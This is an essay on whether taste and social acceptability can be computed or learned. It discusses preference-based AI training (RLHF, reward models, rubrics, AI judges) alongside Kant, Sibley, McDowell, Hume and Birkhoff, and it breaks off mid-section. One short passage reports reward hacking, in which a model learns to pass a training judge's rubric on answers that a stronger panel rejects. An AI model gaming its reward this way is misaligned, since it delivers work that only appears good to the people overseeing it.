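# Whether taste and social acceptability can be computed, and what lived human experience adds to training AI on them

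## What it would mean for taste or acceptability to be computable

Taste is the ability to tell better from worse in matters such as art, design, writing or research ideas, where no fixed test decides. An acceptability judgement is a judgement of how appropriate a behaviour, such as laughing, is in a given situation, such as a funeral. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about what such judgements rest on. The question now matters in practice because companies train chatbots and image generators on large collections of people's preferences, hoping the systems will produce what people find good and avoid what they find out of place. How far that can succeed depends partly on what it means for an algorithm to capture a judgement.

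Most people shown two posters for the same concert can pick the better one at a glance, and for many pairs most will agree. They are worse at explaining their choice. Reasons such as "it's cleaner" or "it has more energy" would also fit plenty of bad posters.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) drew on a survey in which 555 Americans rated everyday behaviours in everyday situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Reading in church averaged about 6.4, probably because participants pictured hymn books and scripture. The survey did not ask about newspapers, but reading one in church would presumably score far lower, even though it is also "reading in church".

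People often agree about cases like the poster and the churchgoer, even though no measurement of either can settle the question. Each of the survey's 555 combinations of behaviour and situation received about 40 ratings, and the reported standard errors imply that individual ratings typically differed from the average by about two points. Ratings hardly varied for the least disputed combinations, but for the most disputed they varied at least as much as random answers would have. Where people do agree, they are not following a rulebook. Strimling and colleagues note that everyday norms are mostly unwritten and that people apply them largely by intuition.

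### Four questions in one

Asking whether taste or social acceptability is computable combines four questions. They concern verdicts, which are single recorded judgements, such as a rating or a choice between two items. Does any step-by-step procedure give the right verdict? Could someone state the judgement as rules or criteria that a person without the skill could apply, making it codifiable? Could a system trained on past verdicts reproduce the judgement on new cases, making it learnable? Does a system that predicts the verdict thereby judge? People who appear to disagree about machines and taste are often answering different questions among these four.

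In one sense, something is computable if there is a procedure for working it out. Alan Turing made this sense exact in 1936, when he wanted to describe what a human clerk could calculate by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions that such a procedure must meet. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it produces the result in a finite number of steps, a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

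The last condition applies only to the method, so the answers may first have come from the insight and intuition that people praise in a good critic. Suppose a museum owns 1,000 posters, which form 499,500 pairs. A critic with a superb eye goes through every pair and records the better poster in a ledger. A clerk with no eye for posters can then give the critic's verdict on any pair by finding the right line. The ledger is a lookup table, a stored list that gives an output for each input, and it meets all four conditions. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) uses the multiplication tables that children memorise as an example, since a child with a big enough table in her head could look up any product instead of working it out. The survey averages form a lookup table too, with 555 lines.

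Any finite set of cases has a table listing the right verdict for each, provided each case has only one. Turing proved that some problems are uncomputable, but his proof applies only to problems with infinitely many possible inputs. A poster stored as an image of a million pixels, with the usual 24 bits of colour per pixel, can take only finitely many forms. The number of forms has about seven million digits, but a table covering all of them still exists in the mathematical sense.

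Nobody could build it. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the same point about the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge takes it for a human. A table holding a reply to every possible conversation of a given length would pass, but it grows exponentially with that length and would not fit in the observable universe. Someone who denies that a machine could pass therefore cannot simply call passing impossible. They must either argue that any successful program would need astronomical resources to run or to write, or concede the behaviour and argue that behaviour is not enough. The same applies to someone who denies that a machine could pick the better poster.

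Aaronson also reports the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that a compact program might exist but take exponential resources to find, so that no human could ever write it. If taste were like that, it would be computable in Turing's sense, but this would not help anyone trying to build a machine that has it. The existence of a program is too easy to establish to be worth arguing about, and the real dispute concerns the other three questions.

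Codifiability requires a rule in the ordinary sense, one that a newcomer can read and use. A program is not enough. A trained neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, also meets Turing's four conditions, since a clerk could in principle do its billions of multiplications and additions by hand, but few people would call that a rule for judging posters. Rules that a newcomer could use tend to have exceptions. "Do not read in church" wrongly forbids reading the hymn book. "Read only what the service calls for" allows the hymn book, but wrongly forbids a tourist from reading a memorial plaque or a small child from opening a picture book. Each exception is obvious when it comes up but hard to list beforehand. Those who think the list can never be completed usually appeal to tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do and cannot fully put into words.

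To test whether verdicts are learnable, researchers hide some of them, train a system on the rest and count how often it matches the hidden ones. The museum's ledger fails this test completely because it has no entry for poster 1,001. A system that passes must have found some regularity in the examples, even if no one can say what it is. Learnability also comes in degrees, and because people disagree, even a perfect learner will not match every individual verdict.

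A machine that predicts people's judgements may not be making judgements itself. In the study by Strimling and colleagues, participants rated how appropriate a behaviour was, while the AI models estimated the participants' average rating. The researchers distinguish this from "genuine, human-like social understanding", but they defend the comparison by arguing that a person who rates a behaviour is already estimating a shared standard. This argument has some force for acceptability, since someone who says that crying on a bus is a little awkward is largely reporting how people would react. It is weaker for taste, though. A designer who calls one poster better is not claiming that most people would choose it, and may well think that most people are wrong. A machine could therefore come closer to judging acceptability than to judging taste, even if it predicted both equally well.

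### How preference-based training works

Most of the evidence on learnability comes from preference-based training, which uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to train it to produce outputs they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify. He gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. A reader can only say which poem they prefer, whereas a chatbot's answer to who is president of the United States is either right or wrong.

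The process starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Paid annotators see a request and two answers, and choose the better one. Some projects use finer scales, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training often reduces these to a plain choice. Comparison suits taste because recognising the better of two answers is far easier than writing a good one. But it also discards a lot of information, such as whether either answer was any good. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call pairwise comparison a very limited form of feedback, since people also teach by demonstrating, correcting and commenting.

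The verdicts then go into a reward model, a model trained on verdicts to give each output a score. In the usual design it is a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it reads a request and an answer and returns a single number. No annotator ever supplied such a number, so the designers need a bridge from scores to choices. They use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

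P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of every 100 comparisons. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same result, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the annotator chose. With scores of 1 for A and 0 for B, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so the choices the model rated less likely change the scores most. Over many pairs, the predicted win rates approach the real ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on the technique behind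 many image generators, describes the reward model used there as a "learned judge" fitted in the same way, so the method also applies to the posters. Midjourney, an image generator, shows its users several pictures for each request, and according to Lambert, such companies use the users' picks in training.

The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale. When two annotators compare answers whose scores differ by 1, each picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, so they agree only about 61% of the time. Reported figures are similar. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports agreement of 63% among annotators in early work at Anthropic, and 76% at OpenAI, which had screened its annotators for agreement. Choosing at random would give 50%. The formula gives the same score difference whether a 73% win rate comes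 from people who all lean slightly towards A or from a firm majority facing a firm minority, and a single score can fail badly in the second case. Metz and colleagues go further, noting that a true reward function may not exist where people judge by aesthetic criteria.

The last stage does not involve the annotators. The model being trained writes several answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A limited number of human verdicts can therefore shape far more answers than people could read. But training now optimises for the score, which only approximates what the annotators liked, so designers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. One popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the main model directly on the pairs.

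### Other sources of reward

Human verdicts are expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes. The cleanest is an automatic check, a program that tests whether an answer is correct. This works well for mathematics and programming, because software can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method depends on a verifiable ground truth. Taste by definition has none, although a program can still check some related requirements. If someone requests a goldfish poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good.

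*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit, natural-language criteria that an evaluator can check one at a time. A rubric shows which criteria an answer met and which it missed, whereas a reward model returns one unexplained number. Of the methods in current AI training, rubrics rely most directly on the assumption that taste and acceptability can be written down as explicit criteria.

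An example in Lambert shows how much judgement a rubric can leave to the grader. The request is for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. One criterion demands exactly five distinct artefacts, which anyone can check by counting. Another demands that the answer convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". The rubric labels both hard rules, but the second doesn't help a grader who can't already tell an intriguing description from a dull one. Somebody still has to make that judgement, though now for one criterion rather than the whole answer.

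In training, the judge is usually another language model. It can work through a rubric or compare two answers under general instructions, such as to weigh relevance, depth and creativity and to ignore length. AI judges are attractive because they are cheaper than people. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI verdict less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human verdicts are noisy with little bias, while AI verdicts are consistent but biased. Models tend, for example, to prefer their own answers. Collecting more verdicts averages out noise but doesn't remove a shared bias, so AI verdicts can reliably teach a model the wrong taste. Lambert finds that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, though nobody has established exactly what the human data adds.

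Spelling out the criteria also does not remove the gap between the score and what we want. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rubric scores as still being proxies, because the model learns to pass the rubric as the judge used in training applies it, and that judge sometimes accepts answers that a stronger panel rejects.

There are four competing views of what any of these methods could achieve. The first is that no set of rules, however long, captures taste or acceptability. The second is that rules can't capture them, but a system can still learn to judge them from the verdicts of good judges. The third is that judging well requires living a human life, with a body and a stake in how things turn out, so a machine could at best imitate the results. The fourth is that there is no single judgement to capture, because people, groups and occasions differ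 too much for one answer to be right.

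## The argument that no set of rules captures taste or acceptability

Immanuel Kant argued in 1790 that no set of rules can fully capture good judgement about beauty. Twentieth-century philosophers made the same claim about good conduct and about the words people use to describe works of art. These philosophers were mostly explaining how people judge, and said little about what a machine could learn. Critics of artificial intelligence later applied similar arguments to machines.

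### Kant on beauty

On Kant's view, someone who calls a rose beautiful means that anyone who sees it ought to agree and share her pleasure, whereas someone who says she likes olives doesn't expect everyone else to like them. Yet she cannot prove that the rose is beautiful to a person who disagrees, because her judgement rests on a feeling and does not bring the rose under a concept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains. If they disagreed about whether the rose is red, she could appeal to what counts as red. She has no such concept to appeal to for beauty, so no rule can compel the other person to agree. Kant took a position between philosophers such as David Hume, who treated taste as an expression of feeling, and rationalists, who treated beauty as an objective property of things.

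Kant describes two ways of judging. In determining judgement, a person already has a concept and applies it to a particular thing, as a botanist does when she identifies a flower as a rose. In reflective judgement, she has only the particular thing and must look for a concept that fits. Judging beauty is reflective, but the search never ends in a concept. Normally the understanding, which supplies concepts, directs the imagination, which organises what the senses take in. When someone looks at a beautiful thing, the two work in harmony without that direction, and she feels the harmony as pleasure. Kant calls this "a conformity to law without a law", in the translation quoted in *A neural network account to Kant's philosophical aesthetics* (beim Graben, 2024). The parts of the rose seem to belong together as if by a rule, but nobody can state the rule.

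This leads to what Kant called the antinomy of taste, a pair of claims that both seem true but conflict. The first is that judgements of taste cannot rest on concepts, because people could then settle their disagreements by proof, and the second is that they must, because otherwise it would make no sense to argue about taste or expect agreement. Kant answered that the two claims use "concept" in different senses. In his view, judgements of taste rest on an indeterminate concept rather than a determinate one, which would have conditions that people could check. The indeterminate concept gives the demand for agreement a basis without providing a means of proof. This answer is less satisfying than it sounds, because an indeterminate concept is not a concept in Kant's usual sense.

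Kant also needed to explain why other people should share the pleasure. He argued that it comes from the same mental capacities that everyone uses to perceive ordinary objects. Critics object that if all perception involves the free harmony of these capacities, everything should look beautiful. If only some perception does, then perceiving ordinary objects alike does not show that people ought to feel alike about a rose. This objection may undermine Kant's right to demand agreement, but it does not provide a way to prove that something is beautiful.

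Kant denied that "roses in general are beautiful" is a judgement of taste, because it generalises from many separate judgements. A reward model trained on people's ratings of flowers also generalises from separate judgements. By Kant's standard, the model could be right about every rose without ever having judged one beautiful, because judging a rose beautiful requires feeling pleasure in that particular rose. His argument therefore doesn't limit how well a machine could predict people's ratings.

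### Sibley on why a description is not enough

The British philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that no set of non-aesthetic features is ever enough to guarantee that an aesthetic term applies, such as "serene", "delicate" or "garish". Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can tell that a painting uses pale blues and greens or has kneeling figures in the foreground, which are non-aesthetic features, but it takes taste to tell that the painting is serene or lacks balance.

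Suppose a friend describes a vase over the phone as pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled. These features typically go with delicacy, but they go just as well with being insipid, anaemic or washed out. Even if the friend adds the thickness of the rim and the exact shade of pink, the listener may still reasonably wonder whether the vase is delicate. She has to look at it to tell, because the effect of each feature depends on the others. The same pale colour can make one picture delicate and spoil another.

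Plenty of ordinary words also lack strict definitions, so Sibley had to show that aesthetic terms are different. "Intelligent" has no fixed list of conditions, but if we learn that someone grasps instructions quickly, marshals evidence well and solves hard chess problems, at some point we can no longer deny that she is intelligent. An offer and an acceptance make a "contract" unless there is fraud, duress or another defect. But a person can be told every feature that counts towards something being "delicate", and be assured that nothing counts against it, and still not know whether it is delicate.

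Sibley conceded that an object's features can rule out an aesthetic term, though they cannot establish that one applies. If we are told that a painting in the next room consists only of one or two bars of very pale blue and very pale grey on a pale fawn ground, we know without looking that it is not garish. We would have to see it to know whether it is restful or insipid. He also allowed a few marginal exceptions, such as glassware, where thinner often means more delicate.

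This explains the trouble with the museum rubric's demand for "a sense of intrigue and mystery", since "intrigue" works like an aesthetic term. A designer could replace it with features a grader can check, such as an unknown maker or an unexplained inscription, but a dull description could contain them all. A written criterion could still rule out some failures, such as an answer that gives only catalogue numbers.

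Aesthetic argument still has a point. Critics point to a patch of colour, offer a metaphor, compare one painter with another or sweep an arm to show the movement of a line. When this works, the listener sees what the critic saw, even though the critic hasn't proved anything.

### McDowell on conduct, and how to follow a rule

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that what a good person knows about how to behave can't be codified either. "Avoid hurting people's feelings" is good advice most of the time, but sometimes someone else's right matters more. A manager who gives a promotion to the person who earned it will upset the colleague who did not, and should do it anyway. We could add an exception for rights, but then a case will come up in which insisting on a right is petty. However carefully someone writes the code, she will eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically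 seems wrong to her, even if she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

On McDowell's account, a good person sees which fact matters. Suppose her friend is in trouble on the night of a party. The friend needs comfort, the host is expecting her, and the party will be fun. She sees her friend's trouble as the fact to act on, and no ranking of concerns drawn up beforehand could pick out the right fact in every such case. McDowell was writing about virtue, but acceptability judgements have the same structure. Laughing at a funeral is usually out of place, but if the widow is telling a funny story about her husband, stony silence may be worse.

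An opponent might reply that a person who judges consistently must be following some formula, even if she cannot state it, and that otherwise her judgements are mere whim. McDowell answered with Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits his odd rule as well as the normal one. Further explanation may not help, because he can interpret that oddly too.

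Most pupils do go on as we expect. McDowell quotes Stanley Cavell's view that nothing guarantees this except people's shared interests, feelings, sense of humour and sense of what is similar to what. Even arithmetic depends on that shared background, so visibly depending on it doesn't make judgements of kindness any less rational. This removes one reason for thinking a hidden formula must exist, but it doesn't prove that there is none. For that, McDowell relied on Aristotle's observation that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and on how implausible a complete code looks to anyone who tries to imagine one.

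Three years later, Saul Kripke gave the argument about rules a more sceptical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

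By that rule, the answer is 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both operations, so her past answers cannot show which one she meant. Her disposition to give the ordinary sum does not settle the question either, because her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ only there. Dispositions also concern what she would answer, whereas what she means by "plus" is supposed to settle what she should answer. Kripke's own solution looked beyond the individual to a community whose members check and correct one another's use of the word.

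### Polanyi's bicycle and Dreyfus's computers

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people recognise a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how. He also discussed the skill of balancing on a bicycle. For a given angle of lean, the curvature of the rider's path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Good cyclists do not know this rule, and telling it to a beginner would not keep her upright.

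The bicycle example supports a weaker conclusion than the vase example. A rider's knowledge of how to balance is tacit, but someone else can discover the formula behind it and write it down, and an engineer could build it into a self-balancing machine. A critic's inability to explain her choice therefore does not show that no explanation exists. Kant and Sibley made the stronger claim that even an ideal observer with an unlimited vocabulary would find no features that guarantee beauty or delicacy.

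The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned these ideas into an argument about computers. As Dreyfus (1991) recounts, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon supposed that brains and suitably programmed computers both produce intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* attacked the assumptions behind their approach. According to *Existential phenomenology and cognitive science*, these assumptions included the beliefs that a program can formalise human thought and that our knowledge of the world comes in separate, explicit pieces. Dreyfus thought that skilled people respond to a whole situation, and that a rule is no help to someone who doesn't understand when it applies. If that understanding consisted of more rules, those would need further rules in turn.

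Computer scientists were unconvinced by Dreyfus's argument. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply to an earlier version of it, Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that there was none. This was a fair logical point, though Dreyfus was largely right about the programme he was attacking. In the reissue of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described that programme as belonging to "a bygone period of history". His target was a computer "programmed with rules and facts", and today's chatbots do not work that way.

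### From "no rules" to "no machine"

Alan Turing (1950) agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but he saw a gap in the argument that people therefore cannot be machines. If a fault makes a traffic light show red and green together, for example, it is perhaps safest for a driver to stop, but stopping may cause some further difficulty. Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", are precepts that a person can be aware of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. A person's behaviour may follow such laws even if nobody can complete the list of rules, and a machine needs only the laws.

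A reward model, for example, is a neural network that learns from past verdicts. Its designers never write a rule that pale colours count towards delicacy, so the model can follow an exact procedure without any rule of the kind that Sibley and McDowell said was missing. Taste and acceptability could therefore be learnable even if no set of rules captures them.

Sibley and McDowell both made claims that fit this possibility well. Sibley held that we learn aesthetic terms from samples and examples, and that a thing's aesthetic qualities depend on its non-aesthetic features. If two vases match in every detail of shape, colour and surface, it is hard to see how only one of them could be delicate. A complete description would then determine whether a vase is delicate, even though no useful generalisation does. McDowell described pupils who see a few cases, hear some loose talk about them and then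 handle new cases correctly. He also allowed that knowledge of a physiological mechanism might give us good scientific grounds for predicting what someone will do.

Sibley also imagined something close to a reward model, sixty years before reward models existed. He described a man who hides his lack of taste by studying what others say and generalising from it. By induction and shrewd guessing, the man often says the right thing. Sibley claimed that he is still not exercising taste, because he guesses that a vase is delicate rather than seeing that it is. No amount of accuracy would refute this claim. Sibley also claimed that a slight change in an object could ruin the man's calculations at any time. This is an empirical prediction, which researchers could test on a machine by altering a poster slightly and checking whether the machine's verdict still matches people's.

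The inference fails, but a machine may still be unable to learn taste. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study its replies and then predict its answer to a number they had not tried. A clerk with the instructions could have worked out every reply, so the program was codifiable, but in practice nobody could learn it from examples. Whether taste can be learned from examples depends on how regular the verdicts are and what the learner starts with, and neither side can settle those questions by arguing about rules.

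### Going on to new cases

Suppose a network has learned from the museum's 1,000 posters and matches the critic on every pair the researchers hid from it. Defenders of the original view reply that countless other procedures would match those pairs equally well but give different answers about the next style of poster, just as plus and quus give the same answers until the numbers reach 57. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that producing outputs that fit a pattern is not enough to follow a rule, because a rule-follower must take part in a practice where others can evaluate their performance, correct it and ask for reasons. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, similarly argue that a speaker is answerable to a continuing practice, whereas a model under test is measured only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed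 cases".

This rejoinder applies to people as well as machines. The sceptic's challenge was originally about people, and a human critic's past verdicts do not determine her next one either. To count against machines in particular, the rejoinder must identify something that people have and machines lack. Continuing correction is a poor candidate, because developers can keep collecting verdicts and retraining. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that artificial agents, trained by reward on a shared task, developed a regular and publicly checkable system of signals without being given the rules. According to the paper, whether the agents follow those rules or merely behave in accordance with them depends on one's philosophical commitments, but their behaviour is the same either way. The shared feelings and interests that Cavell described are a better candidate,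 particularly if having them requires a body and a stake in what happens.

The rejoinder is more persuasive as a warning about where learned patterns may fail. Barman and colleagues examined models that had learned addition from sums up to a certain length. The models were almost always right up to that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer sums, although the rule for adding had not changed. They also examined six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. Models like these had learned something that matched addition on familiar cases but diverged from it on longer ones, as in Kripke's story.

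Such a failure is easy to find in addition, because anyone can compute the right answer to a sum of any length. It is harder to find with taste, where no one knows the right answers in advance. When a new style of poster appears, the only way to find out whether a network judges it correctly is to ask people, and they may take a while to decide.

### When something new becomes relevant

Another version of the worry starts from the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They asked how a program can represent everything an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. Philosophers widened this into a question about relevance, and Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a series of robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too.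 Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, but the bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. A third, told to ignore whatever is irrelevant, sits still while it lists thousands of things to ignore.

In a 2026 preprint, Chenyu Yang describes taste as the frame problem applied to evaluation. Judging well means attending to features of the context that no fixed list could include beforehand. Suppose a band's poster shows the concert hall in flames, and everyone finds it witty and striking. If the hall burns down the night before the concert and people die, the same poster becomes appalling. The survey of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation has a similar limit, because the researchers had to decide in advance which facts would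 define a situation.

Yang concludes that current language models have craft without taste, because text leaves out much of the sensory and situational context that judgement depends on. Yang allows that other architectures might escape this limit, and that models already handle most professional judgement, which consists of applying codified frameworks. The example of the poster suggests that the conclusion conflates two problems. A model that sees only the image cannot know about the fire, and neither could a critic who had not heard the news, but giving the model the news solves that problem. The model might still fail to connect the fire with the poster, and only this second failure is a frame problem.

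The frame problem's effect on trained networks is less clear than its effect on the programs of the 1970s. Those programs needed explicit instructions about what to consider, whereas a network learns from examples how much weight to give different parts of its input. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tested language models on the frame problem with written tasks, and the results suggest that some of them can give meaningful and stable answers. But whoever writes such a task has already solved much of the problem by choosing which facts to include, so answering it is easier than noticing unprompted that last night's news has made a poster inappropriate.

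The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the frame problem to show that the most interesting activities of the mind cannot be modelled computationally. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* replies that his argument assumes a standard of rationality that people could not satisfy either. *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) concludes more modestly that the frame problem supports the view that exceptionless principles cannot fully systematise morality, but that people can master morality without them.

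The argument is therefore much stronger against written rules than against learning from examples. It gives good reason to expect that written criteria will exclude some bad work and behaviour but will rarely be enough to identify the good. It also raises the suspicion that a system trained on people's verdicts may match them closely on familiar kinds of case, then go wrong without warning when a new style appears or a new fact becomes relevant. A high score on verdicts withheld from training does little to remove this suspicion if they come from the same collection, because those cases resemble the ones the system learned from. A better test would compare the system's verdicts with fresh ones from people, using posters in styles that did not exist when training ended or familiar posters in changed circumstances.

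## The argument that taste can be learned from good judges' verdicts

Someone has to decide whose verdicts a machine should learn taste from. The Scottish philosopher David Hume faced much the same problem in 1757, when he looked for a standard to settle disagreements about poems and paintings. He concluded that the standard is whatever good judges agree on. Later writers tried to replace judges with a formula for beauty, but most researchers have since gone back to collecting verdicts.

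### Hume's true judges

Hume accepted that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who contemplates a thing. Yet nobody believes that everyone's taste is equally good when one work is far better than another, even though this seems to follow, since a feeling cannot be false. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume wrote that someone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton seems as absurd as someone who thinks a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He explained this by saying that certain qualities in objects naturally please people, but that many people are in no condition to notice them, just as a man with a fever cannot judge flavours.

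He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste the wine in a large cask. Both say it is good, but one complains of a slight taste of leather and the other of a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key proves that the two men noticed something real that the others missed, but not that leather makes wine worse. For that, Hume relied on how people react when a quality is strong enough for anyone to notice. If a man dislikes a strong taste of leather but cannot detect a faint one, the fault is in his palate. In the arts, Hume's equivalent of the key is a general rule about what pleases, drawn from works that people have long admired. If a critic accepts the rule in examples he likes, and it also applies to a work he misjudged, he must admit that he missed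 something. Hume gave rules a larger role than Sibley did, but his rules only summarise what has pleased people.

Hume called the "joint verdict" of true judges "the true standard of taste and beauty". A true judge has the good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose, and the delicacy to notice small differences. She has practice in the art, has compared many works of different quality, and is free from prejudice, such as friendship with the author. Few people meet all these conditions.

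On this view, taste is partly a matter of evidence. Whether a poem is good depends on what qualified judges conclude about it under good conditions, and even someone with no ear for poetry can investigate that. The judges do not have to explain their verdicts, so the approach can work even if nobody can put taste into words.

An obvious objection is that the argument is circular. If good poems are the ones that true judges like, and true judges are the people who like good poems, we learn nothing about either. Hume raised the problem himself when he asked where to find such critics and how to tell them from pretenders. He replied that these are "questions of fact, not of sentiment". We can find out whether a critic has read widely or is related to the poet without first deciding whether the poem is good.

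The reply works well for practice, comparison and prejudice, but less well for delicacy, because nobody can independently check whether the qualities a critic detects in a poem are there. Hume thought the best test of a critic's delicacy was her response to works admired across many nations and ages, but this test relies on earlier verdicts about which works are good. He would have said that those verdicts deserve trust because people with different languages, governments and religions went on admiring Homer for two thousand years, long after anyone had a reason to flatter him. Such lasting admiration is evidence for the verdicts, though a poem's survival also depends on which books scribes copied and schools taught.

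Developers who train models on verdicts have the same difficulty. They can check an annotator's experience easily enough, but when they screen annotators for agreement, as OpenAI did, they are choosing judges by their verdicts, which is the problem raised in the objection.

### Formulas for beauty

A good formula for aesthetic value would remove the need to find good judges. The American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed a formula in 1933. He thought that perceiving an object takes effort, which grows with the object's complexity (C), and that the order (O) we find in the object rewards this effort. He therefore defined the object's aesthetic measure as M = O/C.

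Birkhoff had to define order and complexity separately for each kind of object. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff’s Aesthetic Measure*, sets out his version for polygons:

M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C

C is the number of straight lines on which the polygon's edges lie. V is 1 if the left and right halves mirror each other, and 0 otherwise. E is 1 if the shape looks well balanced, and can fall to −1 if it does not. R gives up to 3 points if the shape looks the same after a partial turn. HV gives up to 2 points for fitting a regular grid, and gives both points when every edge is horizontal or vertical. F subtracts up to 2 points for faults such as very sharp angles.

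The edges of a square resting on one side lie on four lines, so C is 4. The square scores 1 for mirror symmetry, 1 for balance, 2 for rotation and 2 for fitting the grid, and has no faults. Its measure is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 0) / 4, or 1.5. The twelve edges of a six-pointed star lie on six lines, so C is 6. The star scores 1, 1, 3 and 1 on the same features, so its measure is 6/6, or 1.

No polygon scores higher than the square on Birkhoff's measure. The order of a polygon cannot exceed 7, so a shape with five or more lines scores at most 7/5, or 1.4. The best triangle scores about 1.17, and the next best four-sided shape, an ordinary rectangle, scores 1.25. Birkhoff warned that this kind of reasoning becomes "a mere game if carried too far".

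In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists asked volunteers which objects they liked, and the answers did not follow Birkhoff's formula. His defenders can reply that he wanted to measure form alone, without usefulness, colour or the viewer's education, whereas the volunteers reported their overall preferences. But then the formula needs other evidence that it measures beauty, and Birkhoff mainly offered his own impressions of the objects he had scored, so he was still relying on a human judge.

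*On the mathematics of beauty* (2017) recounts that the psychologist Hans Eysenck ran experiments and argued that order should be multiplied by complexity instead of divided by it. Eysenck and Birkhoff therefore disagreed about whether complexity makes a thing better or worse, and only people's verdicts could show who was right.

*On the beauty of vases* (Hübner and Ufken, 2023) tested Birkhoff's formula for vases. Sixty people, most of them students, rated 25 simple drawings of vases that differed in width and in how strongly their sides curved. The formula gave the 25 vases only two different scores. These scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.20, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

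The researchers then fitted an equation to the ratings, using only width and curvature, and it explained 96% of the variation in the averages. This figure overstates the equation's accuracy, because the equation had nine adjustable numbers for 25 averages and the researchers did not test it on new vases. As Sibley would have expected, the effect of width depended on curvature. People preferred narrow vases among those with gentle curves but rated them lowest among those with strong curves, perhaps because their necks looked too thin to hold more than one flower.

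The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a formula that takes the viewer into account. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, started from data compression, which means storing something in fewer bits by exploiting its regularities. Someone who has seen many faces can store a new one cheaply if it is close to the average, because she only has to record the differences. Among comparable things, Schmidhuber argued, the most beautiful to a given person is the one that she can store in the fewest bits. What she finds interesting is a separate matter, and depends on how fast she is getting better at compressing it:

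I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

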